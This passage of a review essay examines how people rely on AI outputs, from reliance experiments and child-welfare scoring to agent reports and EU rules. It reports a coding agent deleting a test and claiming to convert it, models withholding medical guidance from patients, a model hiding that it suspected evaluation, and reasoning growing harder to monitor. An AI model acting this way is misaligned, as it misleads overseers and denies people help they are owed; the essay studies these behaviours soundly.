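All the evidence so far depends on what models write or do. Researchers can also inspect a model's internal activity without relying on the model's own account. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) describes a way to translate this activity into ordinary language. One language model turns a pattern of activity into a short description, and a second tries to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. The researchers train the two together and give higher rewards to descriptions that allow a better reconstruction.

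A description could in principle help the second model without being true, for example by working as a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not directly reward descriptions for being understandable or faithful, so they checked important findings by other methods. They also found that AI agents with the tool did better than agents without it at investigating a model with deliberately bad behaviour.

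During checks before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool also produced evidence that Claude sometimes believed it was being evaluated and did not say so. This affects nearly every result in this section, because a request for one of four letters and a probability looks like an exam, and a model may be more careful in an exam than when answering a nurse in a hurry. Zhang's coding sessions avoid this problem because the agents were working for real users. But nobody knew in advance which of the agents' claims were true, so a person or another model had to judge them afterwards.

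Inspection from outside is becoming more important because models reveal less in writing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. The AI Security Institute's monitor depends on written reasoning, which also showed that the coding agent knew about the deleted test. If the next agent doesn't write down what it knows, a reader will see only that the tests passed.

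Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. These monitors are external even when the model that writes the descriptions began as a copy of the one it describes. If the hospital could read the trainee's thoughts, it might catch him sending out a reading he doubted, which would make the physician safer. But the trainee would be no more trustworthy than before, and the physician would learn of his doubt only if the hospital told her before she sent the patient home.

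## Experiments on how people respond to explanations and signals

Even if the hospital tells the physician that the scan reader has low confidence in its output, she may ignore the warning, misread it or give it too much weight. Experimenters study such reactions by giving people a series of cases with known answers, showing them an AI system's output for each, and varying what appears next to it. They then check for *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

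### How the experiments measure reliance

Some experimenters ask people for their own answer before revealing the AI's, and count how often they switch when the two differ. Others show the AI's output from the start, which is closer to the physician's situation but makes agreement harder to interpret. A physician who would have seen no clot anyway hasn't relied on the system by agreeing with it. Agreement is also harder to interpret when there are few possible answers, because someone who ignores the AI and guesses on a yes-or-no task will still agree with half of its wrong outputs.

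Many studies also ask people how much they trust the system. Suppose a hospital gives its physicians 100 scans without the coloured overlay and 100 similar scans with it, and the scan reader gets 80 right each time. The results might look like this:

| | Without overlay | With overlay |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 68 | 72 |
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | 14 | 6 |
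| Appropriate reliance (of 100) | 82 | 78 |

With the overlay, the physicians trust the system more and accept 86 outputs instead of 74. But eight of the twelve extra outputs are wrong, so the physicians make more mistakes overall. A hospital that measured only trust would conclude that the overlay helped.

The total in the bottom row can also mislead. If the system had been right on 95 scans and the physicians had accepted and rejected outputs at the same rates, the overlay would have raised appropriate reliance from about 84 to 87. The physicians would still be much worse at catching errors with the overlay, but this would have little effect on the total because there would be few errors. Experimenters therefore need to report separately how people treat right and wrong outputs.

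*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars judged whether 16 asking prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and from the technical details, with a written explanation of each. Between the barest display and the fullest, the share of right advice that people followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, while the share of wrong advice that they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. Correct decisions rose from 61.8% to 66.9% because the advice was usually right.

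Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Per 100 decisions, people with the fullest display wrongly rejected about seven fewer outputs and wrongly accepted two more. If accepting a wrong output is more than about three and a half times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the display did more harm than good. Missing a clot is easily that much worse than calling a radiologist unnecessarily. But the increase in wrongly accepted outputs was small enough to be chance, so the experiment is better evidence that the display failed to help people catch errors than that it made them worse at catching them.

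Participants in every group would also have done better by accepting all the advice, which was right 75% of the time. In a review of 106 experiments cited by Mishra and colleagues, people working with AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

### Early results on explanations

Many early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its outputs. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these studies was much better at the task than the people. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone, the AI 87%, and the two together 75%. Anything that persuaded people to agree with the AI more often, even an uninformative explanation, would have raised their accuracy.

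Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive and to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people in each condition passed the screening. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. People who also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, reached 88%, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations brought no significant benefit on the other tasks either, even when they were written by people who had the right answers.

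On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects nearly cancelled out. On the book reviews, explanations helped slightly when the AI was wrong. Most of its mistakes on those reviews were ones that people found easy to judge, and participants may have seen enough mistakes to become suspicious. Participants also learned whether each answer was correct right after giving it, feedback that a physician working at night does not get.

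One interpretation is that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and mostly ignore its content. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) takes this view, citing experiments in cognitive science and a neuroradiology study in which GPT-4's fluent explanations led people to defer to it even when it was wrong.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people make a reasonable choice about whether checking an AI's explanation is worth the effort. If checking takes as long as doing the task, many people will skip it and accept the output. If so, they would check more often when the task is hard and the explanation makes errors easy to see. The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people, who chose which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit, correctly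 80% of the time, and highlighted a path to it as an explanation. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In small mazes, the highlighted path made no difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which 170 people attempted, people accepted clearly fewer wrong exits when they saw the path (an estimated difference of 1.74 on the statistical model's scale, with a 95% interval from 0.89 to 2.76). Written directions such as "left, up, right" were no better than no explanation, presumably because they took so much work to follow. The 15 people who saw a version in which the path turned blue after crossing a wall accepted no wrong exits. In a separate study, 114 people accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.

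These results show that the failures in earlier experiments were not inevitable. But the mazes made errors unusually easy to catch, because every wrong explanation contained a mistake that anyone could see. The physician's overlay may show no such mistake, because it can fall on the right blood vessels even when the system has misread them. If the system reports a clot, it could circle the place for her to check, but if it reports no clot, she would have to search the whole scan.

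### Explanations next to the evidence

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) argues that researchers have to evaluate an explanation's plausibility (whether it is easy to understand), faithfulness (whether it is true to what the model did) and utility (whether it helps people decide). An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and it can be both without being useful. Sun's thesis includes *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), which reports a fact-checking experiment on utility.

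The 208 participants each saw eight claims, such as one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, an AI predicted "true" or "false" and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants could open the two documents it had relied on. One group saw an explanation of the prediction, another an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain, and the rest saw only the prediction and the percentage. Everyone then chose whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research.

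| What participants saw | Used right predictions | Used wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and percentage only | 73% | 36% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% |

The differences between the groups could all be due to chance. If we count "do more research" as rejecting the prediction, each of the three groups responded appropriately about 69% of the time. Participants still rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than none, so their ratings were a poor guide to how the explanations affected their decisions.

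The groups probably did equally well because they could all read the documents. Participants said they used the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than anything else on the screen. Those without a written explanation opened all the documents 83% of the time, compared with 55% and 57% in the other groups. The explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading without making decisions noticeably worse, which could help someone with many claims to check.

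What would happen outside the experiment is less certain. Warren and colleagues put the documents one click away, told participants to regard them as reasonably reliable, and allowed five minutes per claim. In an earlier study of chatbot answers that linked to outside sources, people clicked on a source only 22 to 28% of the time. The physician is probably more like those users, and she would have to consult a scan that takes a specialist to read.

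*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports experiments on chatbots that analyse records of events. When claims came with citations to the underlying analysis, people judged correct claims to be more accurate and incorrect ones to be less accurate. Both effects are desirable, but they came from separate experiments, and participants rated the claims rather than acting on them.

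Explanations can raise people's confidence without improving their accuracy when people have nothing to check them against. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, although their confidence had increased. The statistics imply a sample of about 27, so the figures are rough. People who were more confident before they saw the AI's answer were less likely to adopt it when it conflicted with their own. This is sensible for someone who knows what she is good at, which suggests that appropriate reliance requires some self-monitoring by both the physician and the system.

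The used-car experiment shows that people can misread even a simple display of a system's workings. Participants followed the AI's advice more often when they could see that its verdict from the photographs agreed with its verdict from the technical details. But Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the two verdicts agreed. In many real systems, agreement probably is some evidence that the AI is right, so this habit may serve people better there. Seeing the two verdicts disagree did not change people's decisions, which is more worrying.

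### Confidence scores

A confidence score is easier to use than an explanation, because the physician doesn't have to work out what it implies about this output. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested whether people use such scores sensibly. They asked 72 crowdworkers to predict from census data whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. Participants answered each case, received information from an AI and then chose between its prediction and their own. Some also saw how often the model was right about similar people, in a message such as "The model's prediction is correct 8 times out of 10." The researchers had checked that these numbers were accurate.

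People who saw the AI's confidence scores chose its prediction much more often when its confidence was above 80%. Without the scores, people chose it about equally often at every confidence level. But the scores did not make final decisions noticeably more accurate.

There seem to be two reasons. When the AI was confident, people usually agreed with it already, so trusting it more would have made little difference. When it was unsure, people's own answers were even less accurate than the AI's, so relying on their own judgment would not have helped. System B had the same problem when the hospital sent its hardest scans to a person who got only 60% of them right. A warning that a case is hard helps only if someone can do better than the AI on it. The experiment was also small, with nine people in each of its eight conditions. A follow-up replaced the scores with charts of what had influenced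 each prediction and found no benefit, but it had only nine participants.

In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence did better than the AI alone, perhaps because people and the AI found different cases difficult. But every participant who got help from the AI saw its confidence, so we cannot tell how much the confidence scores contributed. The researchers coded a sample of 409 participants' descriptions of how they had used the AI, and only 22% mentioned its confidence. About 6% described a cutoff, such as accepting any answer above 85%.

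People also follow uninformative confidence scores. In the fact-checking experiment, Warren and colleagues balanced the claims so that the AI was right just as often when its certainty was low as when it was high. Like the identical scores of system A, the percentage could not help participants tell right predictions from wrong ones, but they had no way to know this. They used 63% of the high-certainty predictions and 47% of the low-certainty ones. This is a mild case of what Karnatak and colleagues describe as misinformed deference, in which paying attention to a misleading signal does not help the user.

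The number itself was also confusing. For the windmill claim, the AI predicted "false" with 31% certainty. Someone who read this as a probability would conclude that the claim was probably true. But the researchers had calculated certainty from how evenly the model's probabilities were spread, and no participant could have guessed that from the screen.

### What people infer from a chatbot's wording

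Most chatbots don't display a confidence score, so people have to judge an answer by how it sounds. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how far those judgments differ from the model's confidence, which they took from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Users normally can't see these probabilities. The 301 participants read a question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated how likely the answer was to be right. They saw either multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, or short trivia questions, answered by a version of GPT-4o.

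People overestimated how often the models were right. The models' internal probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better than people did, so the models had some information about which answers were doubtful that their ordinary prose did not convey. In Jones's terms, this is a failure of signalling by a system with at least a little self-monitoring. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

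In a second set of experiments, with 179 of the participants, the explanations opened with words expressing low, medium or high confidence. People adjusted their estimates accordingly. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became better calibrated and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is among the clearest evidence that a better signal can improve people's judgments of an AI's answers.

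Some of the overestimation that Steyvers and colleagues found may reflect people's experience with easier questions, because they selected questions across the whole range of model confidence and the models got only 50 to 63% of them right. The models are also several generations old. The improvement depends on developers choosing to make the wording follow the model's internal probabilities, since the same opening words would be just as persuasive if they didn't match those probabilities.

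Hedges can change what people do as well as what they believe. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to accept wrong answers. Warren and colleagues' own explanations of uncertainty were much longer. They often listed several passages, some that raised the AI's certainty and others that lowered it, and some participants found them contradictory. A short warning may be easier to act on than an accurate explanation of why the AI is uncertain.

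### Whether reliability scores are enough

Dorsch and Deroy's case for reliability scores works only if people respond to information about reliability, and the experiments show that they do. Zhang's participants delegated more cases to the AI when its confidence was high, even when they could not see its predictions. The trivia and multiple-choice experiments show that people can also use information about reliability when it is expressed in words.

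But responding to a score leads to good decisions only if the score separates right outputs from wrong ones, and people cannot tell from the screen whether it does. They also need a better option when the score is low. For example, a physician who sees "62%" and can call a radiologist is much better off than one who can only look at the blurred scan again.

Dorsch and Deroy also want systems to explain their reliability scores. The fact-checking experiment tested almost exactly this kind of explanation, and it made no detectable difference to people's reliance. The experiment might have missed a small benefit, and better explanations might do more. For now, there is more support for showing people a good score than for explaining it.

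None of these experiments compared a system that reports its reliability with one that participants had reason to think morally trustworthy, so they largely don't test Dorsch and Deroy's main claim that moral trust would add nothing useful. They are evidence against the stronger claim that a score is all a user needs.

### Labels and lists of functions

A label describes a whole system instead of one output. *John's Research* lists a 2025 paper by Dorsch and Deroy in *Scientific Reports* on whether people evaluate and accept automotive AI differently when it is labeled "trustworthy" or "reliable". The wording matters to their argument because they think "trustworthy" suggests moral qualities that a car does not have.

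Accepting a technology is different from relying on it appropriately. A label is the same on a clear motorway and in heavy snow, so it could change how much drivers use a system but could not help them decide when to take the wheel. If a manufacturer could put the word "trustworthy" on a good system and a bad one with the same effect on buyers, any trust the word produced would be unwarranted under Jacovi and colleagues' causal definition.

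Jones asks for a signal of the domains in which others can count on you, which is more specific than a label. For software, the simplest such signal is a list of what it can do. This list could mislead if people concluded from it that the system was also honest, intelligent or good at other things. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* with 270 American Reddit users. Participants read a post about COVID-19 vaccines beside a panel labelled "AI Assistant". The assistant only summarised the post for some participants, while for others it also tagged the topic and checked the facts. Half also saw a short explanation of why the assistant had produced its output.

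Seeing three functions made people think the assistant could do more, with a standardised effect of 0.40. It had no clear effect on how intelligent the assistant seemed (0.13, not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests) or on three kinds of trust, where the effects were even smaller. The explanation had no reliable effect on any measure, although only 75% of the people who saw it remembered the assistant giving one.

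This is mildly reassuring for anyone who worries that an impressive list of features will make people trust a system with everything. But the researchers chose a sample size to detect medium-sized effects, so a small spread from one judgment to another remains possible. Participants also saw the assistant handle only one post, and all three functions concerned it. The experiment does not show whether someone who has watched a chatbot summarise articles well for a year will then believe what it says about a drug dose. To test that, people would need to use a system for a long time and then give it a new kind of task.

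It is also a little worrying that 17% of people who saw a single function said the assistant had performed more than one, even though the panel stated the number at the top. If one person in six misses a signal that plain, a hospital should not assume its staff have noticed an on-screen line saying that the scan reader is for adults only.

### What trust questionnaires measure

Mao and colleagues measured trust with a questionnaire, as most researchers do. Participants rated statements from 1 to 7, and the statements covered three aspects of trust:

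- *Ability*: the assistant has the expertise to analyse the post.
- *Integrity*: the assistant is honest.
- *Benevolence*: the assistant has my best interests in mind.

The average ratings were 5.4 for ability, 4.8 for integrity and 4.1 for benevolence. These categories resemble the conditions that philosophers discuss, with benevolence closest to Baier's good will, and it is useful to know that people see a system as more able than caring. No AI was running while the participants used the panel. Mao and colleagues had generated the text in advance with a language model, checked its facts and stored it, so participants who rated the assistant's honesty were rating fixed text that other people had edited. The score accurately describes their impression, but it would have been the same if the model behind the panel were usually wrong.

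Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, trace part of the confusion to the word "trustworthiness". Some researchers use it to mean a property of the system, and others use it to mean how trustworthy people perceive the system to be. A questionnaire measures only the perception. If a national survey found that 70% of people trusted medical AI, we couldn't judge whether that was too high or too low without knowing which systems they had in mind and how well those systems worked.

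*Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2023) is the largest survey of this research. It covers 1,156 studies that measured people's trust in AI and excludes those that measured only related things such as reliance. The survey found that most of the work was still exploratory and came largely from Western countries. It also cites an earlier review of 83 studies, which found that researchers often borrowed a definition of trust from the social sciences without building it into their experiments. Two studies that both report an increase in trust may therefore have measured different things.

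Choosing a design by how much users like and trust it can also mean rejecting the most effective one. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with features that forced people to think, for instance by making them wait before they could see the AI's explanation. With these features, people accepted fewer wrong outputs, but also fewer right ones. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

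Trust can change even when the system does not. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, report three experiments in which people gave feedback to a simulated AI whose accuracy stayed constant. In one, the AI drew boxes around objects in photographs. Participants who corrected the boxes trusted the system less, and thought it less accurate, than those who only marked its answers as right or wrong. All the groups thought it was getting worse over time. When the task was to identify a text's topic, and people gave feedback by choosing the most relevant words, they thought the system was getting better.

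This reverses the manipulation test of Jacovi and colleagues. Trust changed while the system's quality stayed the same, so its trustworthiness cannot have caused the change. A hospital that asked its physicians to correct the scan reader's overlays might find a few months later that they trusted the system less. Before replacing it, the hospital should compare the system's outputs with what radiologists later found.

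## Deployed systems and the institutions that check them

Comparing an AI scan reader's outputs with radiologists' later findings means observing the system in use. Observation can reveal things that experiments usually leave out, such as what else people know about a case, what their managers expect of them, and whether anyone tells them when the system goes wrong. But it rarely includes a comparison group, so causes are harder to identify.

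### Child welfare in Allegheny County

Dorsch and Deroy's main example was the family screening tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* says that the county began using it in August 2016, after validation, an ethical review and an independent evaluation. The tool scores each report from 1 to 20, a call screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides.

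For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. The workers often had information that the tool lacked. One family's score seemed high mainly because the records included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Another family's score was low, but the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative, about whom the tool had no data. Parents in custody disputes sometimes reported each other repeatedly, and each report could raise the score.

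In all of these cases, the tool showed a number or a message that investigation was mandatory, without indicating how far to rely on it. One supervisor ran the tool repeatedly on the same case and saw the score drop from 14 to 7, although nothing appeared to have changed. Dorsch and Deroy gave this inconsistency as an example of unreliability, but the drop could also have been a legitimate update, because the tool draws on county records that can change between runs. The supervisor had no way to find out which explanation was right, so in either case the tool failed to signal how reliable the score was.

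Workers tried to discover the tool's limits for themselves. They bet on what the next score would be, or left out a family member and ran the tool again to see how the score changed. They often guessed well, but they wrongly believed that listing more people in a report always raised the score; the model lowers it for additional children. The county had published documentation but deliberately told its own workers little, because the tool's designers and administrators feared that workers would adjust the inputs to get the scores they wanted. The fear had some basis, since one worker admitted to holding back when entering allegations that might raise a score unfairly. But secrecy had not prevented this, and it left workers, who used the score every day, less able to judge it.

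Some workers also followed scores they disagreed with because an analytics team reviewed how often they overrode mandatory investigations, and they did not want to be accused of ignoring the tool. A researcher who measured only how often workers' decisions matched the score would have counted this as reliance, or even trust. Some workers who sent in objections felt that the replies only explained why the score was right, and stopped objecting.

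A study of thirteen workers in one office cannot show how often the scores were wrong or how often the workers were right to override them. To measure these rates, researchers need cases in which they know what the score should have been.

### When the scores were wrong

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes such cases, which arose when a software fault caused database queries in Allegheny to wrongly return zeros for some facts about families. The tool failed to monitor itself, because it could not distinguish a family with no history from one whose history had failed to load, and it displayed a score either way. Most of the displayed scores were close to correct, but some were far off.

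The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had done. Among cases shown with scores of 11 to 15, workers sent almost 60% for investigation if the score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Investigators then accepted more than half of the first group for services, but only 15% of the others. Workers were worse at compensating for scores that were too high, and clearly compensated only at the top of the scale.

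The workers may not have noticed the errors. They could see the correct records in another system, and many had learned the job before the tool existed, but someone who read the file carefully and gave the score little weight would have made the same decisions. Either way, the workers' separate source of information protected some children from the tool's mistake. A physician who can only look at the same blurred scan as the AI has no separate source to check it against.

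The tool did not show which facts had gone into the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that if it had, workers might have seen the zeros and reported the fault, but they might also have relied on the summary instead of checking the original records. We can't tell from the data which would have happened.

The strongest evidence on whether such tools help comes from a randomised trial elsewhere. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied a similar tool that teams of social workers could consult for a randomly chosen set of families (N = 4,681). Children in that set later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The teams did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the tool saved them some searching through a family's history, so they could focus more on recent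 changes.

The tool's developer co-leads the research programme that includes the trial, but the randomisation and the hospital records make the result hard to dismiss. It suggests that a tool can be useful without signalling its own limits if its users have other information and are free to disagree with it. Grimon and Mills did not test a version that reported its reliability in each case, so the trial cannot show how much this would have helped.

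The evidence on race is less settled. Allegheny County's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* includes an estimate that, among investigated reports, the tool cut the gap in home-removal rates between Black and white children from 4.3% to 1.2%. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied the earlier decision to investigate and found that the tool did not significantly change disparities. Both findings could be true, because they concern different decisions.

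### Lawyers, patients and job applicants

Generative AI is harder to study in this way because a chatbot's users may ask it anything and often work alone. Karnatak and colleagues analyse cases from law, medicine and hiring that they chose to illustrate different failures. Only one of the cases is a report of what happened when people used a system at work.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided by a New York federal court in 2023, two lawyers submitted a filing that cited cases invented by ChatGPT. After others questioned whether the cases existed, one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT, which said that they did. The court sanctioned the lawyers and their firm for submitting the fictitious cases and continuing to defend them. The chatbot had twice failed to signal that its answers were unreliable, though the lawyers still had a duty to check them. The second failure matters as much as the first, because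 a warning on the original answer would have been little use if the chatbot dropped it as soon as someone asked for reassurance.

We know about this case because it went badly enough to reach a judge. If a thousand other lawyers used the same chatbot and looked up every citation, no court would have written an opinion about them. Case reports can therefore show that a failure is possible and how it happened, but not how common it is. They also lack a comparison group. Lawyers miscited cases before chatbots existed, and a collection of AI failures doesn't show whether they do so more often now.

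Tests with a fixed set of questions make it possible to calculate an error rate. Karnatak and colleagues cite work by Magesh and others on three commercial legal research tools that link their answers to sources. The tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of the queries. Some of these answers cited a real case that did not support the claim, which is more troublesome than citing an invented case, because a lawyer can expose an invented case with a quick search. To catch a misused case, she has to read it, work out whether the passage was part of the ruling, and check that it is still good law, and the link may save her very little of that work.

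In the hiring case, Wilson and Caliskan audited software without involving recruiters. They gave three language-processing models 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions, and changed only the names on the résumés. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of comparisons by race, and white men's names over Black men's in all 27 comparisons. Jones's question of whom a system is trustworthy toward matters here because a recruiter might be satisfied with the top candidates while the résumés of qualified applicants further down are never read. She would not see the problem by checking the candidates she was shown.

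In the medical case, AI systems withheld guidance they were able to give. IatroBench, a benchmark published in 2026, presented the same clinical facts as either a patient's question or a physician's. Five models gave physicians fuller guidance on average. In one example, a psychiatrist was told how to reduce a drug dose safely, while a patient with the same problem was told to see a professional. In these scenarios, the usual referral was unavailable or had already failed.

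IatroBench also exposed a weakness in automated checking. Of the responses that a physician judged harmful because they withheld help, a language model judge scored 73% as causing no such harm. Many scoring rules for abstention have a similar flaw, because they give a refusal zero points whether it was prudent or left someone without help. A developer who relied on such a judge could make a model less helpful and believe it had become safer.

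One of Karnatak's own projects, a policy research assistant called AVA, provides a rare report on abstention in a working system. AVA has had over 2,200 professional users in 116 countries. When it could search only about 50 reports, it declined to answer 40 to 70% of the time, and users took this as a sign that it was not very capable. After its collection grew to more than 4,000 World Bank reports, it declined less than 10% of the time, and users began to see a refusal as a judgment that the evidence was insufficient.

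Karnatak and colleagues conclude that abstention works only if people can interpret it this way. That is plausible, but a system with 50 reports is limited, so the early users were not really wrong. The collection and the refusal rate also changed together, and the account does not cover whether users made better decisions afterwards.

### Checking work that an agent hands back

Someone who delegates a week of programming to an AI agent may get back thousands of lines of code, a cheerful summary and an "approve" button. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) asks what else that person needs. He distinguishes cybernetic language, which gets people to act, from epistemic language, which helps them understand. The danger is a summary that reads like an explanation but serves only to win approval, as when the coding agent in Zhang's study deleted a test and reported converting it.

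Suppose an agent reports that it resolved a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one. The report could be an honest account or a way of avoiding questions, and its wording would be the same either way. If the agent adds that the older version still referred to a feature that no longer exists, someone can check whether that is true. The reason also implies when the agent should have chosen differently.

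Lumbroso therefore wants the record of every important choice to contain:

- the options the agent considered;
- what it chose;
- why it chose that option;
- how confident it was, and on what grounds;
- what would have made it choose differently.

The convention he uses also requires a finished job to include a list of what the agent did not verify. This is close to what Jones asks of a trustworthy person, because the list shows the user where she can't yet count on the work.

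An agent could fill in such a record with plausible nonsense, so Lumbroso proposes a test. Suppose a hospital's agent decides which scans a radiologist reads first. Its record says that it put one patient first because she was waiting to go home, and that otherwise it would have put another patient first. Someone who sees only the record predicts what the agent would do if the first patient were staying. Testers then give the same model the original task and the altered one, without showing it the record, and check whether the order changes as predicted. They also change something that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of the request form. If that changes the order, the agent may have left out a reason, or its behaviour may be unstable.

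This is a better test of an agent's account of itself than asking whether the account sounds reasonable. It doesn't show whether the choice was good, since an agent can accurately report a bad reason. Nobody has yet run the test on real records. The supporting evidence comes mainly from Lumbroso's own projects, which had no comparison group, and he acknowledges that a skilled user might have got the same results anyway. When he audited ten entries that were supposed to say what would reverse a decision, all ten said what reversing it would cost instead, so even a well-designed form can fail to collect the information it asks for when nobody tests the answers.

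What one person can check is also limited. Lumbroso had agents build a mobile app in a programming language he did not need to read. He could test whether each function worked and read the agents' reasons for their technical choices, but someone else would have had to verify those reasons.

The people who use a system's recommendations may also need checking. In Virginia, judges saw a ticked box when a risk score recommended an alternative to prison. According to a study by Stevenson and Doleac that Lumbroso discusses, judges gave Black defendants sentences 12 to 24% longer than those of white defendants with the same score. Judges did not have to explain their decision to follow or reject the recommendation if the sentence stayed within the guidelines, so the pattern emerged only in later statistics. Requiring reasons might not have narrowed the gap, because people can rationalise a biased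 decision, but it would have given a reviewer something to examine in each case.

### Three levels of evidence

Users who can't check everything themselves must rely on evidence that others collect. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, all at Google or Google DeepMind, point out in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (2024) that someone who trusts an AI assistant is also trusting its developer. Both need to be competent and aligned with the user's interests. An assistant might be excellent at booking holidays and still steer users toward airlines that pay its developer. The researchers propose gathering evidence at three levels, because each has gaps that the next must fill.

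Developers should test whether an AI assistant is safe and how people respond to it over time, keep monitoring it after release, and change its design when they find problems. But they can't foresee every use. Assistants may also interact in ways that no test of a single assistant would reveal, for example when many compete for the same concert tickets.

Developers' own practices are the second level. A company can publish its principles, set up review bodies, keep its internal testers independent of the people building the product, and make claims precise enough that others could disprove them, such as "right on 97% of adult scans from these two scanners" rather than "state-of-the-art accuracy". These practices are limited because companies also want to make money and may have legitimate reasons to keep some things secret. Manzini and colleagues note the criticism that signing up to a set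 of commitments improves a company's reputation at once, while breaking them often has few consequences. By the standards of signalling theory, such a commitment is therefore weak evidence of how the company will behave.

The third level is governance by outsiders, including regulators, auditors, standards bodies and civil society groups. They can check the company's claims, hold it to account and give users a way to seek redress. This is harder when one company makes the underlying model and another turns it into an assistant. The model's developer can't anticipate every application, the assistant's developer may not be able to see inside the model, and each can blame the other.

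This argument, written before such assistants were in general use, is more about who should supply evidence than about what the evidence has to show. Allegheny County illustrates the gap. It had commissioned reviews, published documentation and given outside researchers access, which is more than most agencies do, but its supervisor still could not tell whether to believe the 14 or the 7.

Purves, Sturm and Madock, in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, come closer to Jones's conditions. They treat an AI system as part of the institution that uses it. They call the system trustworthy if it is competent, responds to the morally important facts of the decisions it informs, and publicly provides evidence of both. The emphasis on public evidence may be wrong, though, because evidence also has to reach the person who is about to rely on the system. In Allegheny, the public could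 read about the model online while the screeners guessed at how it worked.

### What documents, audits and the law require

Jones expects certification to help people judge others' competence and signal their own. For AI, the nearest equivalents are documentation, outside audits and legal duties to disclose information. The European Union's AI Act imposes such duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, which include many AI medical devices and software for filtering job applications.

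Article 13 requires instructions for the organisation that will use the system. These must include the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks, and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. Article 15 requires the system to maintain a level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity appropriate to its purpose throughout its life. The provider must also declare the system's accuracy and how it was measured.

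| Check | What it covers | Self-monitoring | Signalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model documentation | The model, its test results, and suitable and unsuitable uses | Covered only if the developer reports how well confidence separates right from wrong outputs | General limits, for whoever reads the document |
| Outside audit | Whatever the auditor chooses to test | Covered only if the auditor records confidence case by case | Covered only if the auditor studies what users see and understand |
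| AI Act, Article 13 | Written instructions on accuracy, limits and risks | No explicit test | Known limits, for the organisation using the system |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | No explicit test | Declared overall accuracy |

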